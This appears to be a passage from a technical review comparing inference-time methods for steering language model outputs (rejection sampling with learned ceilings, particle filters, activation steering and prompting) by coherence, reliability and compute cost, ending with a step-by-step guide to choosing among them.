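*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for particle filters. Its alternative applies rejection sampling at every generation step. Ordinary rejection sampling accepts a candidate with probability ψ/B, where ψ is the candidate's twist value and B is a ceiling on ψ for all texts. When an unfinished text's candidates have twist values far below B, nearly all of them are rejected. Learnable Chernoff Baselines (LCB) therefore trains a second network to set a suitable ceiling for each unfinished text.

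Suppose the fixed ceiling B is 1 and the likely next steps have twist values of 0.05 and 0.10. The sampler then accepts them 5% and 10% of the time. Lowering the ceiling to 0.10 raises these rates to 50% and 100%. Their relative odds stay the same, but the sampler needs only a tenth as many candidates. The lower ceiling introduces a small bias, because a rare candidate with a twist value of 0.20 should be accepted twice as often as one with 0.10, which is already accepted every time. A setting called δ limits how often candidates exceed the ceiling.

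The main language test used LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C.

| Method | Fully correct stories | Computation relative to one draft |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 74.6% | 2.00 |
| LCB, moderate guidance | 74.2% | 1.21 |
| LCB, strong guidance | 81.8% | 1.59 |
| Fixed ceiling, strong guidance | 83.2% | 12.60 |

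Madhow and colleagues then ran a particle filter with the same twist. It achieved higher rewards only when it resampled more often, which made its texts less varied. LCB matched the rewards of exact stepwise rejection more closely than the filter did at every number of particles. LCB followed by a small best-of-N also reached high rewards with less computation than the filter.

This comparison is a fair warning about variety but limited evidence against particle filters, because it used one prompt with a high base rate and five filter runs per setting. The team also averaged over the filter's texts without their final weights, which may understate its results when it resamples rarely. On 102 new prompts, scored by a reward model, LCB's advantage was small. It raised the reward by 0.50 standard deviations with 1.75 times the computation of one draft, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 with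 twice the computation. Simple counts, such as the rate of non-dictionary words, showed no damage to the stories, but nobody rated their coherence.

### Prompting as the baseline to beat

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no extra computation, so another method is worth using only if it improves on a good instruction. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting outperformed activation steering overall. Steering matched or beat prompting only for the most general descriptions of a behaviour, and adding examples to the prompt improved prompting further. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest this may be because a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while fixed steering shifts activations at every token.

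In one test by Eshraghi and colleagues, prompting also raised perplexity only slightly, from 23.0 for unsteered text to 24.1, while full steering raised it to 48.6.

Better steering vectors can still outperform prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, such as topic or style. The resulting vector beat a short instruction on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was 80.3 with steering and 58.7 with prompting. Prompting scored higher on AxBench, where the model must include a given concept in its answers (0.97 against 0.78 out of 2). The team tuned the steering for each concept but gave prompting only a short instruction, so a more careful prompt might narrow steering's lead on the other tests.

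Prompting works less well in long conversations. Over 20 turns, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the new steering vector.

### Counting the cost of a 200-token response

The methods are easier to compare in a common unit, the token pass, which is one run of the language model to extend one text by one token.

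| Method | Token passes |
|---|---|
| Prompting, fixed steering or gated steering | 200 |
| One ten-token deletion | 210 |
| FPCG with ten candidates per sentence | about 2,000 |
| 16 drafts or particles | 3,200 |
| 16 particles, only the first five tokens steered | 3,280 |
| 16 particles, steered throughout | 6,400 |
| Rejection sampling, base rate of 2% | 10,000 on average |
| Rejection sampling, base rate of 0.1% | 200,000 on average |

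The counts for steered particles include the base model's second pass over the steered tokens, which adds 3,200 token passes for full replies and 80 for five-token openings.

Methods with equal counts can still differ in speed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model generated 31.5 tokens per second unsteered and 31.6 with a fixed steering vector. Three methods that compute the steering adaptively slowed it to between 21.5 and 27.4 tokens per second.

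Generating texts in parallel takes far less time than one would expect from the number of token passes. *Power-SMC* took 1.46 and 1.61 times as long as ordinary generation on two 7-billion-parameter models, even though it extended every particle at every step. Resampling itself adds little time. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, best-of-N with four texts took 6.18 seconds per maths problem and a four-particle filter took 6.31.

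**Scoring.** A probe that reads activations adds almost no computation, but a separate language model acting as judge can use more than the generator. Best-of-16 needs 16 judgements, while a filter that checks 16 particles after each of ten sentences needs 160. If the judge rereads each text from the beginning at every check, it reads 17,600 tokens, compared with 3,200 for best-of-16. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) assumes 5 milliseconds to read a token and 20 to generate one. At those rates, without batching, the filter's judge would need 88 seconds of processor time and the generator 64. Storing the judge's intermediate results or checking less often would reduce the judge's time.

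*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that the cache of stored intermediate results dominates memory use for long texts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 16-bit precision, the cache needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so one 200-token reply takes 26 megabytes and 16 replies take about 420 megabytes. A 2,000-token prompt adds 262 megabytes if all 16 replies share one copy, or 4.2 gigabytes if each has its own. If the proposals come from a steered model, the base model needs its own cache as well.

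**Delay before the first word.** At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds to generate. Prompting and steering can show words immediately. FPCG can show each sentence once it has chosen it, so a 20-token first sentence can appear after about 0.4 seconds. Best-of-N has to finish every draft before it can show anything. A particle filter can show an opening early only if all the remaining particles share it.

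Drafting in batches can make rejection sampling faster, but it uses more computation. At a 2% base rate, drafting one text at a time takes an average of 200 seconds and 10,000 token passes. Drafting in batches of 16 takes an average of 3.6 batches and about 11,600 token passes. This takes about 14 seconds if each batch takes as long as a single draft.

### The methods side by side

The table combines these costs with the evidence on coherence and reliability. Costs are in token passes for 200 tokens and leave out scoring.

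| Method | Coherence | Cost | Reliability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Close to unsteered text | 200 | High if the model can follow the instruction, but may fade in long conversations | Strong |
| Fixed steering | Falls as strength rises | 200 | Varies widely between behaviours | Strong |
| Gated or short-prefix steering | Usually better than fixed steering | 200 | Often keeps much of the effect | Moderate, with few joint tests of behaviour and fluency |
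| One deletion, then steering | No direct measurements | 210 | High in one test of truthfulness | Weak |
| FPCG | Perplexity rose in 1 of 12 scenarios | 2,000 | Good for common behaviours, weaker for rare ones | One paper, four models |
| Best-of-16 | Close to the base model, unless the scorer favours bad text | 3,200 | 28% at a base rate of 2% | Strong theory, few tests on prose |
| Particle filter, 16 particles | Small loss in a grammar test | 3,200 | High if early text gives reliable signs | Good for code, thin for prose |
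| Filter with steered proposal | Close to the base model in theory | 3,280 to 6,400 | Unknown | Theory and one related experiment |
| Rejection sampling | The base model's own | 10,000 at a base rate of 2% | Depends on the classifier and the limit on drafts | Mathematical proof |
| VGB, one token at a time | Better than masking | About 20,000 | High with an accurate verifier | Small models, short texts |

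VGB's figure counts only the tokens that the walk adds, and assumes a perfect twist.

### Choosing for a particular behaviour

A few measurements narrow the choice before anyone builds a sampler:

1. Write a good instruction and generate about 100 replies to realistic prompts. Have an independent judge score behaviour and coherence separately. If the results are good enough, stop. With 100 replies, a measured success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 94%.
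2. Generate several replies per prompt, with and without the instruction, to find how common the behaviour is and how much its rate varies between prompts.
3. Check some accepted and rejected replies by hand to estimate the classifier's errors.
4. Cut finished replies halfway and test whether the available scorer can tell which ones will succeed.
5. Compare the remaining methods on new prompts with equal computation, including scoring. Report the share of replies that show the behaviour and stay above a coherence floor.

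The following examples use invented rates.

When the desired behaviour is already common, the simplest method is to check each prompted reply and try again if it fails. If half of the unsteered replies are polite enough and an instruction raises this to 90%, this method needs 1.11 drafts on average, or 222 token passes for 200-token replies. Two attempts reach 99% if failures are independent. A 16-particle filter would use 3,200 passes for almost no gain. If the same prompts keep failing, more attempts will not help much, and those prompts need a different instruction or some steering. If the reply has to appear word by word, a gate or a short steered prefix is the better fallback, since neither has to wait for a finished draft.

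Suppose a rare behaviour appears in 0.1% of the base model's texts, and a good classifier accepts 90% of genuine examples and 1% of other texts. Only 8% of the texts it accepts are genuine, as calculated earlier. If an instruction raises the rate to 10%, the same classifier accepts about one draft in ten, and 91% of those are genuine. Getting an accepted draft takes about 2,000 token passes on average. Making the behaviour more common therefore saves computation and makes the classifier's acceptances more reliable, though its error rates need to be checked again because prompted texts may contain more near misses.

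If no instruction works, the choice depends on why the behaviour is rare. A rate of 1 in 1,024 could mean that ten sentences each have to meet a condition that half of them fail. A filter with 16 particles would then succeed more than 99.9% of the time with 3,200 passes, while rejection sampling would need about 205,000. But if the behaviour depends on a single unlikely turn with a 0.1% chance, 16 particles from the base model miss it 98% of the time. In that case, a steered prefix is worth trying, with complete drafts weighted by p0/q to correct for the steering. This option has the least direct evidence, so it should beat uncorrected steered drafts in a test before anyone relies on it.

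Some behaviours are visible only at the end of a text, such as whether a ten-sentence story ends hopefully. An instruction is a natural first choice because it lets the model work towards the ending from the first word. If 20% of the instructed drafts succeed, best-of-16 will produce a hopeful ending 97% of the time. A particle filter without a forecast of the ending would do no better.

When only 1% of samples succeed, best-of-16 works just 15% of the time, and a forecast becomes more attractive, though training it may take a lot of compute. Labelling 100 prompts as Kortukov and colleagues did, with ten stories per prompt and ten completions after each of the first nine sentences, would take 9 million token passes. About 2,800 best-of-16 replies would take the same number, so training a forecast makes sense only for a system that will generate many stories.

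Forecasts also get harder as the relevant text gets longer. When Yadala Chanchu and colleagues increased the length of text the classifier scored from 50 to 300 tokens, the plain filter's toxicity rate fell from 57% to 29% and the fully adapted filter's from 68% to 47%. One pilot test that takes little compute is to train a small probe on finished drafts and test it on the first halves of new ones. If the probe cannot separate the stories that end hopefully from the rest, the compute is better used to generate additional complete drafts.
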